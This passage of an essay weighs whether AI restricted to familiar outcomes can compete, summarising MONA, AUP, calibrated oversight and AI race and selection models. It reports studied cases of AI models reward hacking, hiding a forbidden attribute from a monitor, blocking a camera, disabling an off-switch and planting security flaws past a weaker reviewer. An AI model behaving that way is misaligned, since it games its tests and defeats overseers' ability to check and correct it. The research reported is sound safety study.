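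In a larger set of games among AI agents, Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 percent, compared with 18 percent for BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this partly to Diplodocus modeling the other players more accurately, since those players blunder less than an agent that imitates them. The advantage therefore came at least partly from knowing human habits rather than following them, and a less constrained rival can know them too. The advantage also depended on who else was playing, since DORA does very well against copies of itself.

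### Rewarding plans that an overseer can foresee to be good

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presents a method that restricts a system's plans rather than how far it strays from human habits. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks that nobody notices. In a reward hack, a system earns a high score by doing something its designers would not want.

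In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action at step i that maximizes the total

r_i + E[γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …],

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. An early action can therefore earn credit for anything it makes possible later, including tampering with the evaluation. MONA replaces the sum of future rewards with an overseer's judgment, so the system maximizes

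r_i + A_i.

The approval A_i is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made before seeing the results. The system can still learn long plans, but training rewards an early step only if the overseer expects it to help.

In the coding test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. It earned reward for correct test cases and for code that passed them, but not for test cases that covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial test cases that its code could easily pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good test cases. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the good test cases. Both methods used the same reward information. The researchers had told the model to act as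 a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of any gap in commercial coding.

The second test involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. In one case it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English rather than Welsh. It scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, while MONA reached roughly the best score possible without it,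 so the gap came from information the system was not supposed to use.

The third test was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the task ended when the camera detected it there. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, which earned them about twice the intended reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

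In this last setting the researchers also varied the overseer's foresight by adding noise to its approval. When they added a lot of noise, the agent had to plan further ahead on its own to do the task well, and longer planning also made the camera trick more likely. Performance under MONA thus depends on how well the overseer can predict what will help. Checking the real results instead of predicting them would give better information, but it can bring the hacking back. In a version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the summaries. The first model soon learned to influence those decisions by hiding nationality in its summaries again.

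None of the three tests measures how much performance a system loses by giving up good surprising strategies, which is the loss that matters most to the competitive objection. In each test, the surprising strategy was bad, so forgoing it improved the result or removed a forbidden advantage. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA also rules out very good strategies that nobody understands. They say that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. They think MONA could still exceed human performance, because people can often recognize a good plan they could not have devised.

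The inventors of MONA advised against using it to train the systems of early 2025. Those systems could do only limited harm, so the inventors did not think the protection was worth its possible drawbacks for most developers, and they recommended closer monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them.

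### Penalizing side effects

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, comes closer to restricting outcomes. It penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reasoned in *Conservative Agency* that breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including whatever the designers really wanted. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore avoid serious damage, even if nobody has listed which kinds to avoid.

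The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(s,a) is the most the agent could achieve from state s after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward R becomes

R(s,a) − λ Σ|Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| / ΣQ_i(s,∅).

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Opening a door lowers one of them to 9, while smashing through a wall lowers them to 4 and 3. The total change is 1 for the door and 13 for the wall. Dividing each by the original total of 20 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.03 for the door and 0.44 for the wall. The agent will use the door unless that route is much worse for its main task.

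Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, and bumped into a person on the way to its goal. The full version of AUP got the best possible result in all five worlds, and the ordinary agent in two. But one world was designed so that an agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best result there was to leave the switch alone and earn no reward. An agent that disabled the switch would have collected the full reward.

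The penalty also has to be the right size. When λ exceeded 1, the agent never reached its goal in any of the worlds. Reaching the goal ended the task and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty outweighed the reward of 1.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a much larger grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live, die and spread by simple rules. The agents earned reward for creating gray cells or removing red ones. Disturbing green cells counted as a side effect but did not affect the reward. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which the system derived from its own random exploration, and compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

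| SafeLife task | AUP's reward compared with ordinary training | AUP's side effects as a share of ordinary training's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Create cells among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

AUP matched or beat ordinary training on reward in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, it earned less and took longer, with episodes of about 780 steps compared with 472. A penalty cannot raise the highest reward an agent could earn, but Turner and colleagues suggest that it helped the agent learn, perhaps by steering it toward useful behavior early on. They accept that avoiding side effects might reduce the performance of an agent that had already found the best policy. A rival with better training methods might therefore remove AUP's advantage in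 these tasks without adopting any restriction.

The same experiments tested a cruder method that penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. This restricts the state of the world more directly than AUP does. It prevented side effects well in the tasks where little changed by itself, but the agent earned less reward than with AUP in all four tasks. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. A restriction to familiar outcomes would be looser, since people are used to many kinds of change. But the result shows how much reward an agent can lose if a restriction also rules out changes that the task requires.

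### Adjusting caution from experience

A developer cannot easily tell in advance how strong such a penalty should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the system runs. The system compares each proposed action with a cautious default, and several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, score both. The more an action's scores differ from the default's, the larger its penalty. The weight of the penalty then changes after every action:

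λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where ℓ_t is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.27 after a violation and falls by 0.03 after a safe action. One violation in ten actions keeps it steady. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate settles at or below α, whatever situations the system meets, provided that the default is always safe and the overseers' scores for every other action differ from the default's.

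Researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions, the most thorough using 9 to 12 rounds of work and the most cautious 1 to 4. About half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to plant a security flaw in the most thorough solution. A weaker model then reviewed the solutions in ten calls, each of which included only four other files from the project.

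| Selection rule | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

A developer who accepted flaws in 5 percent of solutions solved about half as many problems as one who ignored them. Part of this gap comes from the design of the experiment. The cautious solution was weaker because the agent had less time to write it, and there was no thorough solution guaranteed to be free of flaws. The 29 percent also includes every solution that passed the project's tests, even those with a planted flaw, which a customer who cared about security would not value fully.

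The gap was much smaller in the second experiment, which used text-based adventure games where a player can gain rewards by lying, stealing or harming others. In one game, an unconstrained Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent averaged a reward of 54.0, with ethical violations in 21.5 percent of its steps. With a target of 15 percent, the calibrated agent had violations in 12.7 percent of steps and averaged 55.5, which is no real difference given the variation between runs. At a target of 5 percent, the average fell to 39.5. Mild caution did not measurably reduce the reward because ethical choices in the game often earned as much as unethical ones, but stricter caution ruled out moves that would have earned more.

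A simpler method, telling the agent to behave well, has also worked in games of this kind. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), a language-model agent without ethical guidance scored the most points and committed the most violations. Adding an instruction to behave well reduced the violations and kept the score similar. The experiment used a small model, so this is weak evidence about newer agents.

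Calibration fits restrictions on outcomes less well. The controller learns from violations, so some have to happen before it becomes cautious. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If a violation permanently changes society in an unfamiliar way, there may be no later attempt in which to apply a higher penalty.

### Constraining agents by the consequences of their actions

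*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favors for one another when a favor may damage the work of an absent team. Among favors set up as traps, a penalty on harming that team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same seven points. Part of the improvement in safety thus came from helping less. The results suggested that agents could keep granting favors, and carry them out more safely, when they instead received automatic reports of errors their earlier changes had caused. Better information about consequences may therefore reduce how much help is lost to a restriction.

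*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared agents that received no forecast of their actions' effects, agents that saw a forecast, and agents whose actions the forecast constrained. The constraint raised GPT-5.6 Terra's safety score by 5.78 points and lowered its usefulness score by 4.66. For the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, it raised the safety score by 8.29 points and lowered the usefulness score by only 1.22. Showing Qwen the forecast without constraining its actions lowered its safety score by 3.41 points. The same restriction can therefore reduce usefulness about four times as much for one developer as for another, depending on the model.

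Of these tests, this one comes closest to a working restriction on outcomes, because it blocks actions based on their likely effects rather than on how unusual they are. But the agents worked in test environments whose designers could define a safe result in advance.

The agents in Overman and Bayati's experiments had at most 12 rounds of work per software problem and 100 steps per game, so the results may not hold for tasks that take days or weeks, such as original research. Over a longer project, a restricted agent might fall a little further behind a rival at every step, or it might avoid mistakes that would later force the rival to start again. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly tested whether finished systems behave dangerously. Such tests can find risky behavior, but they don't measure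 how much performance a developer would lose by training it away.

The performance gap between restricted and unrestricted systems was small or absent in experiments where ordinary means led to good results, such as the adventure game at the looser target and most of the SafeLife tasks. The gap was large where the only safe option was a weak default, as in the software test, or where the penalty treated every change as damage. AlphaGo Zero's victories suggest that it can also be large where the best strategies differ greatly from human practice.

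Almost all of these experiments restricted behavior, and even those that penalized changes to the world used a score that their designers already knew how to interpret. For example, a Go program was scored on whether it won, and software on whether it passed its tests. A system restricted to familiar outcomes would instead give up whatever a rival gains by bringing about a state of the world that nobody yet knows how to score.

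## How a performance gap becomes a loss of market share or power

A restriction can reduce performance without putting anyone out of business. How quickly a less constrained rival can turn its advantage into customers, resources or power depends mainly on whether the advantage compounds.

### The arithmetic of displacement

Divide a market, or a whole economy, into two sides. The restricted side has output R, which grows at a rate g, and the less constrained side has output V, which grows at g + d. Both rates are annual and compound continuously. The restricted side's share is s = R/(R + V), so its odds, s/(1 − s), equal R/V. After t years,

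ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(R₀/V₀) − dt.

The log-odds of the share fall by d each year, however fast the whole market grows. A 50 percent share has log-odds of 0 and a 10 percent share has log-odds of −2.2, so the share takes 2.2/d years to fall from 50 to 10 percent.

| Growth gap d | From 99% to 50% | From 50% to 10% | From 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 230 years | 110 years | 120 years |
| 0.1 | 46 years | 22 years | 24 years |
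| 0.5 | 9.2 years | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |

At d = 0.02, the restricted side would take about a century to fall from half the market to a tenth. That gives it time to improve its systems, and the gap would probably change long before then. At d = 0.5, the same fall takes four or five years.

A side can lose share while it grows. If the restricted side's output grows at a rate of g = 0.03 a year and its rival's grows faster by d = 0.1, the restricted side's share falls from 50 to 10 percent in 22 years, but its output nearly doubles. People who use restricted systems would be richer than before, as long as the other side left them alone. They would be in trouble if they had to outbid the rival for land, electricity or computer chips, or defend themselves against its army.

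### When a one-off gap starts to widen

The table assumes a growth gap, which is a lasting difference in growth rates. A level gap is a difference in output or quality that does not widen with time. In the earlier example with normally distributed payoffs, the rival earned 24 percent more than the quantilizer. If both sides have equal resources and grow equally fast, the restricted side produces 45 percent of total output and keeps that share. A large enough level gap can still be ruinous. In the Pareto example with exponent 2, the rival earned 100 times as much, which would leave the restricted side with about 1 percent of total output from the start.

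Reinvestment can turn a difference in the level of performance into a difference in growth rates. Suppose a restricted firm earns 8 percent a year on its capital, a rival earns 10 percent, and both reinvest everything. The rival then grows faster by about 2 percentage points a year. If its owners instead took a fifth of their earnings as dividends, the two firms would grow equally fast, so the outcome depends on how much each firm reinvests as well as on how well it performs.

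Reinvestment also stops compounding if returns fall as capital accumulates. In the textbook growth model, output is AK^α, where A is productivity, K is capital and α is less than 1. If both sides save at the same rate and their capital wears out equally fast, their output levels off, and the rival ends up ahead by a factor of (A_V/A_R)^(1/(1−α)). With α = 1/3, a 25 percent advantage in productivity grows into a 40 percent advantage in output and then stops growing, which leaves the restricted side with 42 percent of the combined output.

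Gains could compound faster when AI is used to improve AI. Suppose a system's capability A grows at the rate kA^φ, where k measures how well its developer turns capability into further progress. If φ is below 1, percentage growth slows as capability rises, so a follower with the same k gradually closes the relative gap. If φ is 1, the ratio between them stays fixed. If φ is above 1, the leader pulls away even with the same k. With φ = 2 and k = 0.1, a system that starts at 1.25 reaches 10 after seven years, while one that starts at 1 reaches 3.3, so a 25 percent lead grows to 200 percent. The leader's capability would become infinite a year later, so the formula can only describe a limited period.

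Nobody knows which case is realistic. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who spoke at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, argued without offering measurements that runaway self-improvement needs at least proportional returns to intelligence, and that most real-world returns diminish.

A restriction might also lower k, which would create a growth gap even at φ = 1. A faster training algorithm is a familiar kind of result, so a restriction on outcomes might lower k only slightly at first. It would lower k more once the next improvement required building a system whose effects on society people had no basis for judging.

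### Contests with a single prize

In some contests, such as a race for a patent or for a decisive military advantage, the leader takes everything. The restricted side can then lose the whole prize because of even a small gap in performance level, though luck also affects who wins. Suppose each side's result is its average performance plus independent, normally distributed luck with standard deviation σ, and the rival's average is higher by Δ. The restricted side wins with probability Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 47 percent for a gap of 0.1σ, 24 percent for a gap of σ, and 2 percent for a gap of 3σ.

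A small handicap hardly matters in a single contest. It matters more if each prize helps the winner in the next contest, for example by paying for more computing power. But the side with the restricted AI could also win the first prize by luck and build on that.

### Copying whatever works

So far we have taken d as given, but people with good intentions might keep it near zero by using the same methods as their rivals. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. For example, if an unaligned AI invests well because it wants money for paperclips, an aligned AI can make the same investments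 and give the proceeds to its users.

Christiano builds on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, who also proposed the quantilizer. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each controlling as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep 99 percent.

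Restricted systems can do much of what it takes to gather resources, because earning money, buying land and making allies are all familiar, and so is saving the proceeds until people agree on how to use them. A restriction that applies only to the final use of resources is no disadvantage while restricted and unrestricted systems are still gathering them. It becomes one if the fastest way to gather resources involves creating unfamiliar outcomes. For example, the most profitable company might be one staffed by a billion digital minds, copied when business is good and deleted when it is bad. A restricted system could not found that company, even if its owners intended to spend the profits on something familiar, such as hospitals.

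Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers the failure to align AI at all the most important. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. On the essay's page, 23 readers estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough. The median was 28 percent, and Kokotajlo, who distinguished the three kinds of competitiveness, gave 21 percent. The poll was informal and included only people who chose to answer, but it suggests that the assumption is not settled.

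### Recklessness and scruples

Taylor's theorem applies only to contests in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A contest that could destroy both sides does not meet this condition. The side that minds destruction less has options the other will not copy, a failure Christiano calls recklessness.

Suppose two sides have equal chances of winning a decisive technology. Either can take a shortcut that adds a 10 percent chance of disaster for both. If only one side takes it and there is no disaster, that side wins 70 percent of the time. The reckless side values winning at 100 and losing or disaster at 0. It expects 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 from the shortcut and 50 from holding back, so it takes the shortcut. The cautious side values winning at 100, losing at 70 and disaster at 0. If it holds back in response, it expects 0.9 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70) = 71. If it also takes the shortcut,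 the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 81 percent and it expects 0.81 × 85 = 69. It therefore holds back, and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 27 percent.

Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much for human extinction, because killing everyone deliberately is much easier than doing it by accident. He adds that this depends on technology and could change. His reason does not apply to unfamiliar outcomes, which a rival could cause as an ordinary by-product of making money.

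The other relevant failure is that people care about more than influence. Christiano imagines that an AI with 1 percent of resources spends all of them on the long-run future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs, so the AI could end up with about 10 percent of the influence. He considers this a one-time advantage, which a majority might take back by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest everything it earns. If they instead consume nine-tenths of their earnings every year, the AI's resources grow faster than theirs each year. At a 5 percent return, the gap in growth rates, d, is 0.045, and the AI's share would rise from 1 percent to half in about a century.

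Scruples about how to acquire resources are harder to treat as a one-time disadvantage, since they apply to every new opportunity. Christiano accepts that an agent without them could pull ahead, and that strong scruples probably make the assumption false unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He tentatively expects the overall effect to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources. Restricting an AI system to familiar outcomes works like such a scruple. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often profitable opportunities are unfamiliar, and they could be unfamiliar more often as technology moves further from past experience.

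A rival might also deliberately exploit others' unwillingness to use certain methods. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, suggested in a comment on Christiano's essay that an unaligned AI could choose a method involving great suffering so that others would not copy it. Christiano replied that it was not clear whether this is possible. Restricted systems would also be unable to copy a method that was sufficiently strange, even if it was not cruel.

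### Strategies that people cannot understand

Dai's main objection is that an AI limited to actions people can understand cannot copy a superhuman strategy. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see that the program is getting better positions, but cannot do anything about it without handing every decision to another AI that plays directly to win.

Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival had used to find its strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating it. Dai answered that the rival's procedure plans toward a fixed long-term goal, whereas an AI that follows its users' short-term wishes has no such goal. Christiano said that the assumption addresses this difference, because the assumption is that good plans for long-term impact can be turned into plans for gaining flexible influence. Even an AI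 that knew nothing about its users could look for strategies useful for many different goals.

In the same discussion, Dai distinguished understanding an action from evaluating it. People understand an action if they grasp the reasons for it themselves. They can evaluate an action they do not understand by following a procedure that scores it, perhaps with help from other AIs. A system limited to actions people can evaluate might therefore use a strategy beyond human comprehension, which a system limited to actions people understand can never do.

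The objection therefore applies most strongly to restrictions on methods, since a restriction on outcomes still allows plans that nobody can understand. But an overseer who cannot understand a plan may also be unable to predict its side effects. The restricted side would then have to reject the plan or trust another AI's forecast. Rejecting the plan would give the rival an advantage, and trusting a wrong forecast could lead to the unfamiliar outcome that the restriction was meant to prevent.

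### Contests that agreement can fix

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often treat as one. In the first, competition leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, but each builds more weapons because the other does. Both would gain from a credible agreement, even if it is hard to reach. In the second, competition favors some values over others, and the side with the advantage has no reason to make such an agreement.

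Carlsmith's extreme example of the second problem is "locust-like" agents, which want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn all of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would object to the waste and could agree with others to avoid it. Locusts would refuse such an agreement because they want the burning itself. Carlsmith's less exotic examples include agents willing to lie and steal, and agents that win because they never question whether their strategy is wrong.

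A restriction on outcomes can belong to either kind of contest, depending on what the rival wants. Suppose two firms each earn 10 with restricted systems. If one drops the restriction alone, it earns 12 and the other earns 6. If both drop it, each earns 8, partly because neither likes the resulting world. Each firm does better by dropping the restriction whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 8 unless a binding agreement keeps them at 10.

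If the second firm's owners value the unfamiliar world at an extra 3, they get 11 when both firms drop the restriction, so they will not sign an agreement that gives them 10. But the first firm gains 2 from the agreement and could pay them between 1 and 2 to sign. If the owners value the unfamiliar world at an extra 5, they get 13 without an agreement and would need a payment of at least 3, which is more than the first firm gains. No agreement between the two firms can then preserve the restriction. A company that wants only profit places no extra value on the unfamiliar world, but a movement that considers a universe of blissful digital minds a moral duty may value it so highly that no agreement is possible.

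Carlsmith also distinguishes two sources of the alignment tax. One is the difficulty of giving an AI good values, and the other is that those values rule out some actions. Better engineering can reduce the first. In a restricted system, the first comes from the work of teaching it to recognize unfamiliar outcomes, and the second from the profitable outcomes it passes up because they are unfamiliar. The second would remain even if the system recognized unfamiliar outcomes perfectly.

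If no agreement is possible, Carlsmith sees the standard answer as preventing locust-like systems from arising, or from growing large enough to matter. He thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening, because the power to prevent new competitors could also produce tyranny or stagnation. A commenter on the transcript thought he overestimated the need for prevention, and put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent. In that case, locusts could not easily take what others already hold. The number is a guess, but the reasoning also applies on Earth. Where defenders have the advantage, a faster-growing rival can claim new resources first without being able to seize those the restricted side already has.

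### Selection without a decision

A restriction can disappear even if nobody decides to abandon it. In evolutionary biology, if two types reproduce at rates that differ by d, the log-odds of the slower type's share fall by d per unit of time. The same formula applies to the two sides of a market. Restricted AI systems could therefore become rare because people copy and fund other systems more often.

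Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organization but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about. The blog post *The Future of Human Evolution, The Modern Chicken Evolution* (2019) quotes one of his scenarios, "The Mindless Outsourcers". In it, uploaded minds (people who run as software) start by buying arithmetic from a specialist company because it does the job better. They go on to buy language skills, and then let a hired module make their personal decisions. Each purchase makes sense, but together they may leave nobody who enjoys or understands anything. The LessWrong reference entry *Economic consequences of AGI* summarizes another part of the argument, in which minds living at subsistence level lose out to more efficient ones if they spend resources on culture, which Bostrom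 calls "flamboyant displays".

Every step in the outsourcing scenario has a precedent, so the scenario closely matches the problem of ordinary actions that add up to an unfamiliar world. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes the fitness function, the rule that determines which forms of life multiply.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and militaries will select for AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power, since selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic toward others. The agents need not intend any of this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret,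 because this reduces human control. Hendrycks proposes countering the pressure by designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation.

These arguments indicate the direction of change but not its speed. Lions that kill cubs and viruses that evade immune systems show that selection can favor ruthless behavior, but these examples can't be used to estimate d for AI products, and the table above shows how much depends on d. Selection can also favor docile behavior, as it did when breeders turned wolves into lapdogs by choosing which animals reproduced. Buyers and regulators have some of the same power over AI, and a restricted system could grow faster than an unrestricted one if they favored it.

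### When competition preserves human values

Millidge argues that competition need not destroy what people value, because competition produced those values. Groups whose members cooperate defeat lone individuals, so evolution favored affection, loyalty, and anger at cheaters. He expects a world of many competing AIs to develop something similar.

He also doubts that the fastest competitor takes everything. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common because others adapt to exploit or resist it. In the market model, the gap d would shrink as the less constrained rival grew. If v is the rival's share and d = 0.1(1 − v/0.7), the gap is 0.1 when the rival is tiny, about 0.03 when the sides are equal, and zero when the rival has 70 percent.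 The restricted side keeps at least 30 percent indefinitely. This could happen if restricted systems were better suited to some tasks, or if rivals spent more and more effort fighting one another.

According to Millidge, cooperative values develop only when agents have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, can detect and punish cheating, and meet repeatedly and remember one another. In a standard game that illustrates the last condition, two agents each earn 3 points a round by cooperating, an agent that cheats earns 5 once, and both earn 1 a round after trust breaks down. An agent then gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

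AIs might satisfy some of these conditions better than people do. They could have longer memories and inspect one another's internal workings. But one AI could become far more powerful than the others, or AIs could be so good at calculating when to cheat that they never needed general rules such as "do not steal". Millidge cites liberal societies, which outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries, as an example of cooperative values spreading through competitive success. Carlsmith is more cautious about such evidence because about a century of history tests only a few of the possible political systems.

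Several readers of Millidge's talk objected that cooperation among AIs might leave people out. One compared such AIs to corporations and was glad that corporations can keep agreements and care about their reputations, but said that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another argued that people's habit of cooperating even when they don't benefit makes them easy to exploit once fast, selfish replicators arrive.

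Even if Millidge is right, his argument gives little support to restricting AIs to familiar outcomes. He expects that AIs may merge into "super-minds" and suggests connecting human brains to them so that people can take part. Friendship and fairness might survive in such a world, but it would be as unfamiliar as the outcomes the restriction is meant to rule out. Competition that preserves cooperation can still put a developer who insists on familiar outcomes at a disadvantage.

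### Stopping a rival without copying it

Christiano notes at the end of his essay that a majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad without matching its strategy. Millidge makes a similar point about a world of many AIs, where all those that don't want to be turned into paperclips have a strong reason to unite against one that makes paperclips.

The restricted side could stop a rival without destroying it, for example by taxing its growth. If the restricted side grows by 3 percent a year and the rival by 5 percent, a tax that takes 40 percent of the rival's growth would make their growth rates equal. If the rival grows by 13 percent, the tax would have to take 77 percent. Taxes, courts and trade embargoes are all familiar methods, and restricted systems could help to administer them.

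The majority has to act together while it is still a majority. At d = 0.1, a side that starts with 99 percent of resources holds more than half for 46 years, but at d = 0.5 it has about nine years to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out. But each member gains by leaving enforcement to the others or by quietly dropping the restriction.

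## Races between firms and between states

A developer who is content with a restriction may still drop it when a rival seems close to a breakthrough. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of such races. In nearly all of them, a cautious developer goes slower or spends more on safety, and so reaches the same result later. The models apply only in part to a developer that restricts its AI to familiar outcomes, because some results stay off limits however long it waits. But they do give precise conditions under which a developer can remain cautious while competing with a faster rival.

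### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures the enmity between them.

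Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as se is no greater than Δ, and the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without losing its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the highest such level is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If the teams are equally capable, each keeps choosing a lower safety level than the other until both reach zero.

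*Racing to the Precipice* also concludes that additional teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about rivals' progress can increase it too, because teams that know they are nearly tied have the strongest reason to neglect safety. But each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond to a rival's restraint or haste.

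The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on it, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, for instance if being first brings only a modest advantage. Such a firm has less reason to risk a disaster to win.

### More firms, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to shift toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

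They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. For example, suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 200, and otherwise brings the winner 100. The winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so every firm would rather nobody built it. But if five firms will build it anyway, a sixth expects −80 if it stays out and −70 if it joins with a one-in-six chance of winning, so it joins.

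Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same threshold. They make AGI safer in a market with few firms, because firms spend part of the money on safety, and more dangerous in a crowded one.

According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that convincingly commits to more caution should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This counts against the competitive objection, which assumes that rivals treat another firm's restraint only as a chance to get ahead. In the model behind this result, rivals also benefit from that restraint because they face less pressure to take risks they would rather avoid. The commitment has to be credible, so a restriction that outsiders can check might qualify, but a private instruction that the firm can delete at any time would not.

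*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for profits, the danger a firm imposes on others without compensating them, and the wish to beat a rival. Having fewer competitors would not remove all the pressure, because impatience could lead even a monopolist to hurry.

### When firms can pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Firm i has a capability Aᵢ, which rises at a speed the firm chooses between 0 and 1. Racing means developing at speed 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Pacing means staying near that threshold, which may require a firm to pause until it catches up.

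There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk never falls as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

so its own capability raises its profit at a rate α and its rival's capability lowers it at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit from advancing together. Their profits grow at a rate of α − β when they race and g(α − β) when they pace along the threshold.

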